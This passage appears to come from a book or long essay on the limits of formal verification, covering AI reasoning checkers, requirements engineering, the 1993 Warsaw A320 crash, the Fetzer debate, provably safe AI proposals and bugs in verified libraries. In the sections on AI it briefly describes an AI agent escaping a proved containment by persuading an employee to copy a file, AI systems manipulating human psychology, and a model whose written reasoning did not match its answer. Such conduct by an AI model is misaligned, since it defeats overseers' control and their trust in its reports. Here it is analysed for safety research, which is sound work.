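VeriCoT can check arguments about law or medicine because a language model supplies the missing premises. For example, to get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", it adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The solver Z3 then checks that the step follows. Feng and colleagues say that the system would report a contradiction if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15". This is wrong, because being at most 15 is consistent with being at most 18. The step would merely lack support, and the system would ask the model for another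 premise.

On a set of tax-law questions, 15 per cent of the arguments passed VeriCoT's checks. Of these, 87 per cent had the right answer, compared with 80 per cent of all arguments. On biomedical questions, the corresponding figures were 84 and 81 per cent. These figures measure the accuracy of the final answers, not of the translations. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot guarantee the correctness of the original reasoning or its premises.

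### Amazon's 99 per cent

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4 per cent. They define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent.

The test consisted of 1,689 decisions. The checker approved only 10 of the 558 answers it should have rejected, but also only 169 of the 1,131 it should have approved. About 1 in 18 of its approvals was wrong, and only 42 per cent of its decisions were right. A panel of three language-model judges wrongly approved 30 answers but correctly approved more than twice as many as the checker did.

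An and colleagues argue that wrong approvals do much more harm than unnecessary rejections, because a rejected answer can be revised or passed to an employee. This is reasonable for an airline that has to honour what its chatbot promises. But a customer or employee who sees an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which was 5.6 per cent of the time, not 0.6.

The checker is so strict partly because it has three models translate each answer and rejects the answer if their translations disagree. Compared with using a single translation, this reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but nearly halved the number of valid answers approved. Comparing translations doesn't catch a mistake that all three models make, or a mistake in the translation of the policy itself.

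No one corrected the translations of the policies in this test. In a separate case study, people spent several hours correcting the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The original translation had turned "If your flight operated and you didn't travel, you're not entitled to a refund" into a rule without exceptions, although the policy lists exceptions elsewhere. Another rule entitled passengers who were denied boarding to a refund. The two rules conflicted for a passenger who was denied boarding, so the solver flagged the case as impossible. It could detect the conflict only because the exception had also been translated into a rule. In Ana's case, the translator left the exception out, so there was no conflict for the solver to detect.

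After the corrections, the checker approved 20 of 44 valid answers and none of 18 invalid ones. With so few invalid answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15 per cent. About two-thirds of the test cases had been available during the corrections. Amazon added tools for improving policies in June 2026, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) noted that the quality of the results depends on how well a policy is defined.

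### Newer tests of the translations

A wrong translation can also produce the right verdict. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, collected 950 translations, of which 260 led the solver to the expected verdict but were not equivalent to a reference translation. They trained a model to tell these 260 from the equivalent ones. Given one of each, it ranks the equivalent one higher about 96 per cent of the time. On a smaller set, back-translation into English scored 58 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The reference translations could be wrong or incomplete, so these figures measure agreement with the references, which may differ from what the text means.

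*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) allows a formal translation to be stricter or weaker than the original statement, depending on how it will be used. Its example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One formal version requires a particular security protocol, and a weaker one accepts any valid credentials. Someone enforcing the rule can safely use a version that is too strict, since every request it admits is authenticated, but someone relying on the rule needs a version no stronger than what the rule guarantees.

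Their method uses a solver to order candidate translations by strength. To find a version that is safe to enforce, it starts with a strict one and moves to weaker ones. At each step, a language model judges whether the additional cases still satisfy the original rule. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the result is safe if the model never wrongly accepts these cases. Whether the model meets that condition has to be tested empirically. Experts found the method's choice safe in all 20 cases they reviewed, while choosing the most common translation was unsafe in 5. Among 152 further rules, the method made at least 3 unsafe choices.

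### Whether the printed reasoning produced the answer

A logical check of a chain of thought shows that the conclusion follows from the translated premises, but not that those premises are true. Feng and colleagues note that their system could supply a false premise such as "the sky is purple", so they have a language model review the premises. In the tax-law test, that model rated 84 per cent of the common-sense premises acceptable.

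The check also does not show that the written reasoning caused the model's answer. Perrier describes a successful type check as a certificate of "computational faithfulness", and reports that in 81 per cent of certified runs, at least half of the typed program matched the model's written reasoning. But GPT-5 wrote both the program and the reasoning, so their agreement is not evidence about the computation inside the model. Perrier concedes that the written reasoning may not drive that computation.

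An airline can ignore this question, because it only needs to know whether an answer agrees with its policy. The question matters to people who read a chain of thought to find out why a model gave its answer. In one of the FOLIO problems that Kim and colleagues examined, the correct answer was "false". DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning concluded "uncertain", but the model then reported "true".

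## Whether the formal model describes the real domain

Lean could prove that Ana was entitled to a refund because one of the axioms stated that she had a doctor's certificate. If the certificate is a forgery, the proof is still valid, but the airline pays a refund it doesn't owe. A proof assistant cannot observe the domain, so it cannot check premise 5 of the inference, that the theorem's assumptions hold there. In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson devised a way to write such assumptions down, so that people can see which ones they rely on when they argue that a computer system meets its requirements.

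### The world, the specification and the requirement

Suppose a fuel depot wants an alarm to sound whenever a tank is more than 90 per cent full. The tank contains a float switch, which sends a signal to a computer. Zave and Jackson would distinguish three statements:

- R, the requirement: whenever the tank is more than 90 per cent full, the alarm sounds.
- S, the specification: whenever the signal is on, the alarm sounds.
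- W, the assumption about the world: whenever the tank is more than 90 per cent full, the signal is on.

W and S together imply R, which logicians write as W, S ⊢ R. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) presents this as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. A proof assistant can check the implication, and a programmer can prove that the alarm program meets S, but somebody has to test the switch in the tank to find out whether W is true.

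*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) places requirements in the environment, outside the machine. According to Zave, the environment "is the only thing" when it comes to requirements. The depot's requirement is about fuel, but the program receives only a signal. A specification is therefore a restricted requirement, one that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment.

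W has to describe how the world is, whatever the machine does, while R describes how the customer wants the world to be. Confusing the two can make a proof worthless. If a developer adds "the tank is never more than 90 per cent full" to W, R can be proved even for a system with no alarm, because W now rules out the situation R covers. W and S must also be jointly consistent, or the theorem that they imply R will be vacuous.

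Each basic term also needs what Zave and Jackson call a designation. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines this as an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the environment. For "90 per cent full", the designation would have to specify whether to measure the fuel by volume or by depth. Designations are in ordinary language because someone standing beside the tank must be able to apply them.

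### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed in Warsaw during a thunderstorm. The plane ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two people died, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*.

After touchdown, an A320 slows with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. The spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and press the plane onto its wheels, and the reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Using either at the wrong moment in flight can be fatal, as when a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb in 1991 and all 223 people on board died. The A320's computers therefore blocked the spoilers and reversers until sensors indicated a landing. The spoilers required either both main landing gear struts to be compressed or the wheels on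 both sides to be turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots. The reversers required both struts to be compressed.

Controllers had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* describes a very light touchdown that did not compress the left strut enough for the computer to register a landing. The spoilers and reversers deployed about nine seconds late.

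Here is the argument for the spoilers in Lean, for a plane whose pilots have already armed them:

```lean
theorem enabled_iff_on_runway {Time : Type}
    (OnRunway Compressed Turning Enabled : Time → Prop)
    (W : ∀ t, OnRunway t ↔ Compressed t ∨ Turning t)
    (S : ∀ t, Enabled t ↔ Compressed t ∨ Turning t) :
    ∀ t, Enabled t ↔ OnRunway t :=
  fun t => (S t).trans (W t).symm
```

W is the assumption that the plane is on the runway exactly when both struts are compressed or the wheels on both sides are turning fast enough. S is the rule that the computers followed. The conclusion, R, is that the spoilers are enabled exactly when the plane is on the runway. At Warsaw, the values were:

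| Moment | On the runway | Struts compressed or wheels turning | Spoilers enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| In flight | No | No | No |
| First nine seconds after the right wheels touched | Yes | No | No |
| After the left strut compressed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

S holds in every row, so the computers met their specification. In the middle row, W and R are false. The theorem establishes only that R holds if W and S do, so it is still true, and checking its proof with more kernels would not have made the plane safer.

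At Warsaw, the spoilers and reversers deployed late mainly because the plane had touched down on one side first. Water on the runway contributed by delaying the wheel brakes, which also required the wheels to reach 72 knots. Teachers of requirements engineering often simplify the case to a single false assumption, that the wheels turn whenever the plane is on the runway. In their version, the wheels slide on a film of water without turning, so the computer registers the plane as in the air.

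Only half of W failed. The other half, the assumption that compressed struts or turning wheels mean the plane is on the runway, was true throughout, and it prevents deployment in flight. A rule that required only one compressed strut might have enabled the spoilers sooner, but it would have needed a different W, in which one compressed strut always means that the plane has landed and will stay down. That assumption can be false, because a plane can touch the runway with one wheel and climb away again. Choosing between the two rules requires knowledge of how planes land.

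The official investigation mainly blamed the crew's decisions and listed the braking design as a contributing factor. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that much of the online discussion was qualitative, which makes it impossible to judge which effects were important. A rough calculation suggests that the delay in braking was important. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left wheels at 1,525 metres, about nine seconds later, so the plane was moving at about 84 metres per second. It left the 2,800-metre runway at about 37 metres per second. If it had kept slowing at the average rate after the left wheels touched down, it would have needed roughly another 300 metres to stop, less than the 755 metres it covered during the delay. But braking in those nine seconds might have been weaker than that average, because the plane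 was barely resting on its wheels.

Even if the plane braked promptly, a proof that it stops on the runway would need assumptions about its speed, the wind and the friction of wet concrete. The heavy rain and strong tailwind at Warsaw could have made some of those assumptions false too.

Formalising the system would still have been useful. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the flight crew manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation and found ambiguities and gaps in the description. Formalising the system could have given pilots a clearer account of S, though it would not have corrected W.

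### Fetzer's argument against program verification

The reference model that Godfrey and colleagues teach also includes the program and the computer it runs on. We can conclude that the running system meets S only if we assume that the computer executes the program correctly. In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" that this makes program verification impossible in principle.

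His target was a view that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had expressed in the 1960s. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare's claim that "purely deductive reasoning" from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Fetzer's argument against this has four premises:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by mathematical proof, how a program will perform.
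2. Proof gives certainty only about abstract objects.
3. A program that a computer can run is part of a physical system of causes and effects.
4. People can know how a physical system behaves only through observation, which never gives certainty.

Fetzer argued that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform, but he accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, because he regarded algorithms as abstract.

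Many computer scientists rejected his first premise. *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal that had published the article, complained that nobody in the field was aiming for an absolute guarantee. Hoare's sentence suggests that some people had been aiming for one. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young replied more usefully that verification is a physical science, which aims at highly accurate predictions. The component that computes "and" in a chip does not always behave like the logical operation, but they thought the difference was too small to matter.

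The journal's editor asked John Dobson and Brian Randell to put the dispute in perspective, and they criticised both sides. They accused the advocates of verification of overselling it, and Fetzer of confusing the reasons a program works with the reasons for believing it works. In their view, a proof is evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that nobody can verify any program. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This counterexample does not show that a program can be verified against a specification that some physical machines would violate.

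Barwise's reply to Fetzer is the most convincing. He uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Theorems about a program are theorems about a model of the computer. They apply to the physical computer if the model fits it closely enough, and there is usually no way to prove that it does. The same is true of every calculation about a bridge, so if Fetzer's argument showed that verifying programs is pointless, it would show the same of engineering calculations.

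Barwise adds that models of computers are better than most. People build computers to behave like the model, so they can explain why the two agree, whereas for most natural systems they have only a record of successful predictions.

Fetzer's argument therefore succeeds against anyone who claims certainty about a physical machine, but it does not follow that proofs have little value. Fetzer later insisted he had always accepted that verification could exist "as a branch of applied mathematics", which is close to Barwise's position. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that a proof about a secure system typically assumes that nobody can break the encryption. Each such assumption needs separate support, which need not be a formal proof.

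Fetzer also concentrated on the hardware, which is usually the most reliable part of the system. Billions of processors run every day, and they rarely make mistakes in ordinary arithmetic. At Warsaw, the computers did what their designers intended, but the sensor readings were a poor guide to whether the aircraft was on the runway.

### What a model leaves out

Brian Cantwell Smith examined that weaker link in "Limits of Correctness in Computers" (1985), three years before Fetzer's article. He describes how an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960 because its radar had detected the rising moon.

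Smith argues that building a computer system requires describing the world in terms of selected objects and properties, and that every such description leaves things out. The program and its specification both use this description, so a proof that they agree cannot reveal what is missing from it. But the system acts on the whole world, including what the description omits. Smith concludes that "correct" is a misleading word for a program that has only been proved to match its specification.

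The argument is sound, but a partial model can still be a good one. A model of the A320's brakes can safely omit the colour of the seats. An omission matters if it affects the requirement. Designers cannot list everything they have left out, but they can search for omissions that matter. Designers can also let people with other information intervene. In 1960, officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The pilots at Warsaw could not override the computers to deploy the spoilers.

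Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had raised a different objection in 1979. They argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem through a social process in which other people read the proof, simplify it and use the result, and not from the proof alone. They thought proofs about programs were too long and boring for this, so they expected verification to fail. They imagined a programmer who submits 20,000 lines to an automatic verifier, and predicted that the answer would never be "VERIFIED".

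That prediction was wrong, since engineers have used proof assistants to verify an operating system kernel and a C compiler. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) still thinks De Millo and his co-authors were largely right about how mathematicians' proofs differ from the proofs that programs need. He notes that Leslie Lamport made a similar observation a few years later without concluding that verification was hopeless.

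Their argument applies better to assumptions than to proofs. A correspondent in *Letter to the Editor* (1979), with ten years' experience in statistical software, supported them by distinguishing errors in a program from errors in its specification. He could not recall a case where a proof of correctness would have helped. A proof finds errors of implementation, but people have to find the errors in S and W by reading them and comparing them with the world. Thousands of mathematicians use Mathlib's definitions and notice when something is odd, while the assumptions behind one company's braking system may have only a few readers.

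### Proofs about AI systems

In the fuel depot example, W is one sentence about a switch. Some researchers want to prove that an advanced AI system will not cause serious harm. Such a proof requires a W that covers everything the system might affect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals for doing this. Each uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

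In Zave and Jackson's scheme, the world model is W, and the "safety specification" is the requirement R, because it describes effects in the world. The specification S would describe what the AI system itself does. The certificate proves that R follows from W and S.

The proof can establish an upper limit on the probability of harm, without having to show that harm is impossible. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives the example of a limit relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

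A world model can be inexact as long as it covers a range of possibilities wide enough to include the truth. Researchers call this a sound over-approximation. Suppose an AI system lands a plane at 70 metres per second with 1,500 metres of runway left. If the plane decelerates at a constant rate of *a* m/s², it needs 70²/(2*a*) metres to stop. If the model allows any *a* from 2 to 3, the longest possible stop is 1,225 metres, and the verifier can prove that the plane stays on the runway. If the model also allows for a flooded runway with *a* = 1, the longest stop is 2,450 metres, and the proof fails. Narrowing the model's range makes the guarantee easier to prove but also makes the model more likely to exclude the real conditions.

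A certificate's proved bound on the probability of harm holds only if the model covers the true situation. Suppose the bound is one in a million and there is a 2 per cent chance that the model does not cover the true situation. The overall probability of harm could then be as high as about 2 per cent, and lowering the bound to one in a billion would make almost no difference. The 2 per cent has to be estimated from evidence about the world, such as tests and past failures.

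### The dispute over world models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that nobody has complete formal rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and such data is often impossible to obtain. Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates dismiss limits that engineers have understood for decades.

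In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biology. He estimates that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because researchers do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He favours using AI to write verified software but does not think this can replace other work on AI safety.

R may also depend on a term with no agreed definition, such as "harm", whereas the depot can define "90 per cent full". Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical as well as practical limits.

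The advocates' best examples avoid these difficulties. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. His team extracted the algorithm as ordinary code and proved that it adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an exact definition, and the proof needs no assumptions about the physical world. Tegmark also wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling medicines without them. But the safety figures for a medicine come from trials on people, so the comparison supports measuring risks more than proving limits on them.

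A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* who works with Tegmark replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. He was right about theorem proving, but better provers only make it easier to derive R from W and S, and Dickson's main objections are to W. Engineers can simplify a controller to make it easier to verify, but W may have to describe things they can't simplify, such as bacteria.

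Advocates answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The reply says the approach is intended for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A critic commenting on the reply asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Designers can mostly avoid this question for some uses. For example, an AI system that outputs only a schedule for power stations has little room to manipulate anyone, so its world model can mainly cover the grid. But an AI system that gives people advice needs a world model in which psychology is central, and the critic's question has no good answer yet for such systems.

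The advocates also propose monitoring systems while they run. This is useful even with a proof, because the proof only shows what happens if W holds, and a monitor can check for signs that it does not. A critic in the discussion of the reply overlooked this condition when he or she called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee. At Warsaw, a monitor could have compared the struts with the plane's height above the ground and detected the disagreement. The system would still have needed a safe response, and there may not have been one in the nine seconds after touchdown.

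### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, designed the programme. According to ARIA (2025), the aim was to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs and build a "gatekeeper" AI that would limit the risks of other AI agents. Teams would then apply it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

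ARIA has since abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the necessary capabilities. ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

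The programme now concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity. By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work to contain AI agents and protect code in millions of Android devices. ARIA requires teams to state their threat models and assumptions clearly, and a separate team attacks each verified system.

ARIA attributes the change to urgency and the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. But the change moves the work to a domain where W is easier to support, because most of the assumptions are about computers. There is some evidence that the approach works there. Ammann, who now directs the programme, cites an earlier American project in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter.

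World models for physical applications take a lot of effort to build. One team funded in the first phase studied the supply of medicines, interviewing more than 80 people in the industry and building mathematical models of how the supply chain operates. Ammann's plan of May 2026 still includes power grids, medical devices and epidemics as possible later applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027. She expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. The programme is funding ways for people to examine these and for monitors to compare the world model with new observations.

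Proving that an AI agent is contained can require assumptions about people as well as computers. A proof could show that software in a sealed system has no way to send data to the internet, provided that the hardware works as described and nobody connects the system to another machine. An agent could make the assumption about people false by persuading an employee to copy a file to another machine.

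## Verified programs whose specification was wrong or incomplete

At Warsaw, the computers met their specification, but an assumption about the runway was false. When a verified program has a bug, it is often less clear what went wrong. The developers may reply that the proof did not cover the faulty part, and critics may answer that users were told the program was correct. Settling this requires finding out where the fault was. Suppose somebody verifies a ticket machine that gives change:

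| Where the fault is | Example |
|---|---|
| The theorem states the wrong property | The change equals the price minus the payment, instead of the payment minus the price |
| A needed property is missing | The theorem covers the amount of change, but not whether the machine has the coins |
| A hypothesis excludes the real cases | The theorem assumes that nobody pays more than the price, so it covers no payment that needs change |
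| The model differs from the code | The proof is about whole numbers of any size, but the program stores amounts in one byte, which cannot hold more than 255 |
| The fault is outside the verified part | An unverified driver mistakes a 1-euro coin for a 2-euro coin |

A wrong property, a missing property and a hypothesis that is too strong are specification errors that someone could find by reading the theorem carefully. The other two faults can occur even if the theorem states exactly what the operator wants.

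*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) divides the failures more coarsely, into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions. Its main example is leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Several people have proved that their versions return a text of the right length, but a text's length can differ from its width on the screen. Lean counts an "e" followed by a separate accent mark as two characters, although they occupy one place. Padding this accented letter with dashes to a width of 5 therefore adds three dashes instead of four.

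Some cases fit more than one label. Binary search looks for an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle position of the remaining range, (low + high)/2. People proved it correct for integers of unlimited size, but many programs use 32-bit integers. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 1.6 billion, the sum overflows and the computed middle is −597,483,648. Computer Things remarks that this could be called a wrong property or a false assumption. In the table above, it is a difference between the model and the code.

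### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux

The cryptographic library libcrux, developed by the high-assurance software company Cryspen, includes ML-KEM. This method, defined in the American standard FIPS 203, lets two computers agree on a secret key and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryspen's documentation for this part of the library, *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), listed its arithmetic, its serialisation (conversion between numbers and bytes) and its high-level algorithms as formally verified. According to Symbolic Software (2026), the security firm of the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, Cryspen advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance".

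*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code that nobody had verified. One was a mistake in byte order that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was in a counter that hpke-rs uses to number encrypted messages. The encryption is secure only if no number occurs twice, but the counter had 32 bits and returned to 0 after about 4.3 billion operations. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates this vulnerability as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Two others were in the code that checks digital signatures. Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs, fixed both in March 2026, according to Symbolic Software.

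None of these nine contradicts a theorem. The other four were in the formal specifications and proofs.

### The wrong rounding constant

ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328. To save space, the sender compresses each number to d bits. The recipient expands the compressed number y to 3329 × y / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division on a computer discards the remainder, so a program that wants to round when dividing by N first adds half of N. Here N is 2ᵈ, and the correct formula is:

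(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

Cryspen's specification, written in the proof-oriented language F\*, adds 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹, whatever d is. This is half of 3,329, rounded down, and it is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3,329. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* concludes that the author used it for both functions. These are some of the results:

| d | y | Standard | Cryspen's specification |
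|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 → 0 | 1664/2 → 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 3330/2 → 1665 | 4993/2 → 2496 |
| 4 | 1 | 3337/16 → 208 | 4993/16 → 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3841/1024 → 3 | 4993/1024 → 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 1024/2048 → 0 | 1664/2048 → 0 |

The two formulas disagree on every input for d = 1, 4, 5 and 10, but for d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0. Symbolic Software's claim that they disagree on every input for each d that ML-KEM uses is wrong for d = 11.

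A program that followed Cryspen's specification would hardly work. ML-KEM expands each bit of the secret message with d = 1 and adds a small random error to the result. The recipient reads numbers from 833 to 2,496 as 1 and all others as 0. Under the standard, the sender encodes a 0 bit as 0 and a 1 bit as 1,665, so only an error of more than 800 could flip either bit. Under Cryspen's specification, the encodings are 832 and 2,496, and an error of +1 would flip either one.

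Libcrux's Rust code uses the correct formula, so this mistake did not affect users. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen had not proved that this correct code matches the wrong specification. The relevant module was on a list of modules whose proofs F\* accepts without checking, although Cryspen's status page listed the module as verified.

Symbolic Software adds that completing the proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. This seems mistaken, because the code and the specification give different results. Nobody could have completed a valid proof, and trying to would have exposed the error. The error in the specification survived because nobody checked the code against it.

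The same is true of another error in the ML-KEM specification. ML-KEM transforms lists of 256 numbers into a different form so that it can multiply them quickly. The specification adds a transformed list to untransformed ones, which gives a meaningless result. The Rust code reverses the transformation before adding, and a comment beside the code describes the calculation correctly.

The remaining two faults are of other kinds. A lemma in the serialisation proofs states that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, all fit into one bit. F\* should have rejected its proof, but the build skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that included them. This resembles a forgotten `sorry` in Lean more than a specification error. The last fault was in the proofs for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard. These proofs use axioms to describe certain processor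 instructions, and the description of multiplication was wrong.

### Cryspen's response

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first disclosures on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that not all of libcrux was verified, that the library was still in pre-release, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He took responsibility for a bug in unverified code for one type of processor and said Cryspen was making its documentation more precise. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM findings in response to this post.

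People still dispute whether those findings are bugs in verified code. Bhargavan's sentence is defensible if "code" means the program that runs, since the ML-KEM program was correct in all three cases. But customers who read the status page would have believed that someone had checked the program against the standard, which nobody had done for these modules.

The two sides also disagree about whether all the code is reverified after each change. Bhargavan wrote that it must be, and that Cryspen runs formal verification automatically. Symbolic Software reports that no script in the repository turns on the setting that would make F\* check the slow modules. This evidence is stronger because it is specific and the repository is public. However, Symbolic Software is not neutral, since it sells security services, like Cryspen.

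The rest of the dispute is about conduct. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient. Cryspen's advisory for hpke-rs, reproduced by GCVE, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi.

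Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library. He found that both projects had the same types of failure but differed greatly in how they documented what was verified and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

### A compressor that does nothing

Lean-zip's main theorem is true and its proof has been checked, but the theorem leaves out much of what people want from a compression program. Ten AI agents built lean-zip by converting zlib, a widely used C library, to Lean. In a talk in May 2026, de Moura said that the AI had passed the test suite and "proved the code correct". The theorem on his slide is that for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level, compressing and then decompressing returns the original.

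These two functions have the same property:

```lean
def doNothing (data : ByteArray) (_level : UInt8) : ByteArray :=
  data

def undoNothing (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray :=
  .ok data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    undoNothing (doNothing data level) = .ok data :=
  rfl
```

`doNothing` returns its input unchanged, so it saves no space. A compressor that reversed the bytes would also satisfy the theorem if its decompressor reversed them back, but other programs could not read its files. The theorem does not cover what the decompressor does with a damaged file or one made by another program.

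The specification of a lossless compressor cannot require every file to become smaller. There are 256 different one-byte files, but the only shorter file is the empty one. If the compressor turned all 256 into the empty file, no decompressor could recover the original. A theorem could instead limit how much a file may grow, and measurements could show how well the program compresses typical files.

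Besides the theorem on the slide, the project's proofs cover DEFLATE (the compressed format that zlib uses), Huffman codes (which represent frequent symbols by short sequences of bits) and the CRC32 checksum, according to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. A proof that the decompressor follows the definition of DEFLATE would exclude `undoNothing`, because most data is not valid DEFLATE. That proof would still depend on a correct formal definition of the format, but the test suite provides some separate evidence of compatibility.

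### 105 million test runs

The post is by Kiran Gopinathan, who later reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a proof of `False`. Gopinathan had a Claude agent test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times.

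They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but two other faults:

- The archive parser, which reads ZIP files, trusts the size stated in the file. A 156-byte file that claims to contain several exabytes makes the program request that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the stated size with the real one first.
- Lean's runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size when it reserves memory for an array of bytes. If the request is for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum overflows to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that into them.

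One fault was in the archive parser, about which no theorems had been proved, and the other was in the runtime, which is part of the trusted base, so both were outside the verified part. Gopinathan calls the parser fault a missing specification, which is also reasonable if one takes the whole library to be verified.

The absence of memory errors is weak evidence about the proofs, because Lean normally prevents a program from reading outside an array whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. The result mainly supports writing such software in Lean. The tools also looked for crashes and memory errors, while the round-trip theorem is about wrong output.

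Several commenters on Hacker News objected that the title "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug" implied that a proof had failed. One compared it to finding a bug in files that a test suite did not cover, then announcing that the suite had proved the program free of bugs. Gopinathan replied that the entire binary was a fair target, because someone who loses bitcoins through a buffer overflow is no better off if the fault was in the runtime.

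The critics are right about the theorem, which will still be true after both faults are fixed. But de Moura's phrase "proved the code correct" does not specify which theorem was proved or which files it covers, so Gopinathan had good reason to test the whole program.

Bugs where verified code meets unverified code were known before AI systems wrote proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), examined three systems in which several computers cooperate. It reported 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Most were at the boundary with unverified code, such as the code that handles files and network messages.

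The cryptocurrency protocol Balancer lost about $128 million in November 2025, although parts of it had been formally verified, according to Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness*. Nethermind, which sells verification, also attributes about 80 per cent of the previous year's losses to causes such as stolen keys, which no proof about code would have prevented.

### Theorems that cover only accepted inputs

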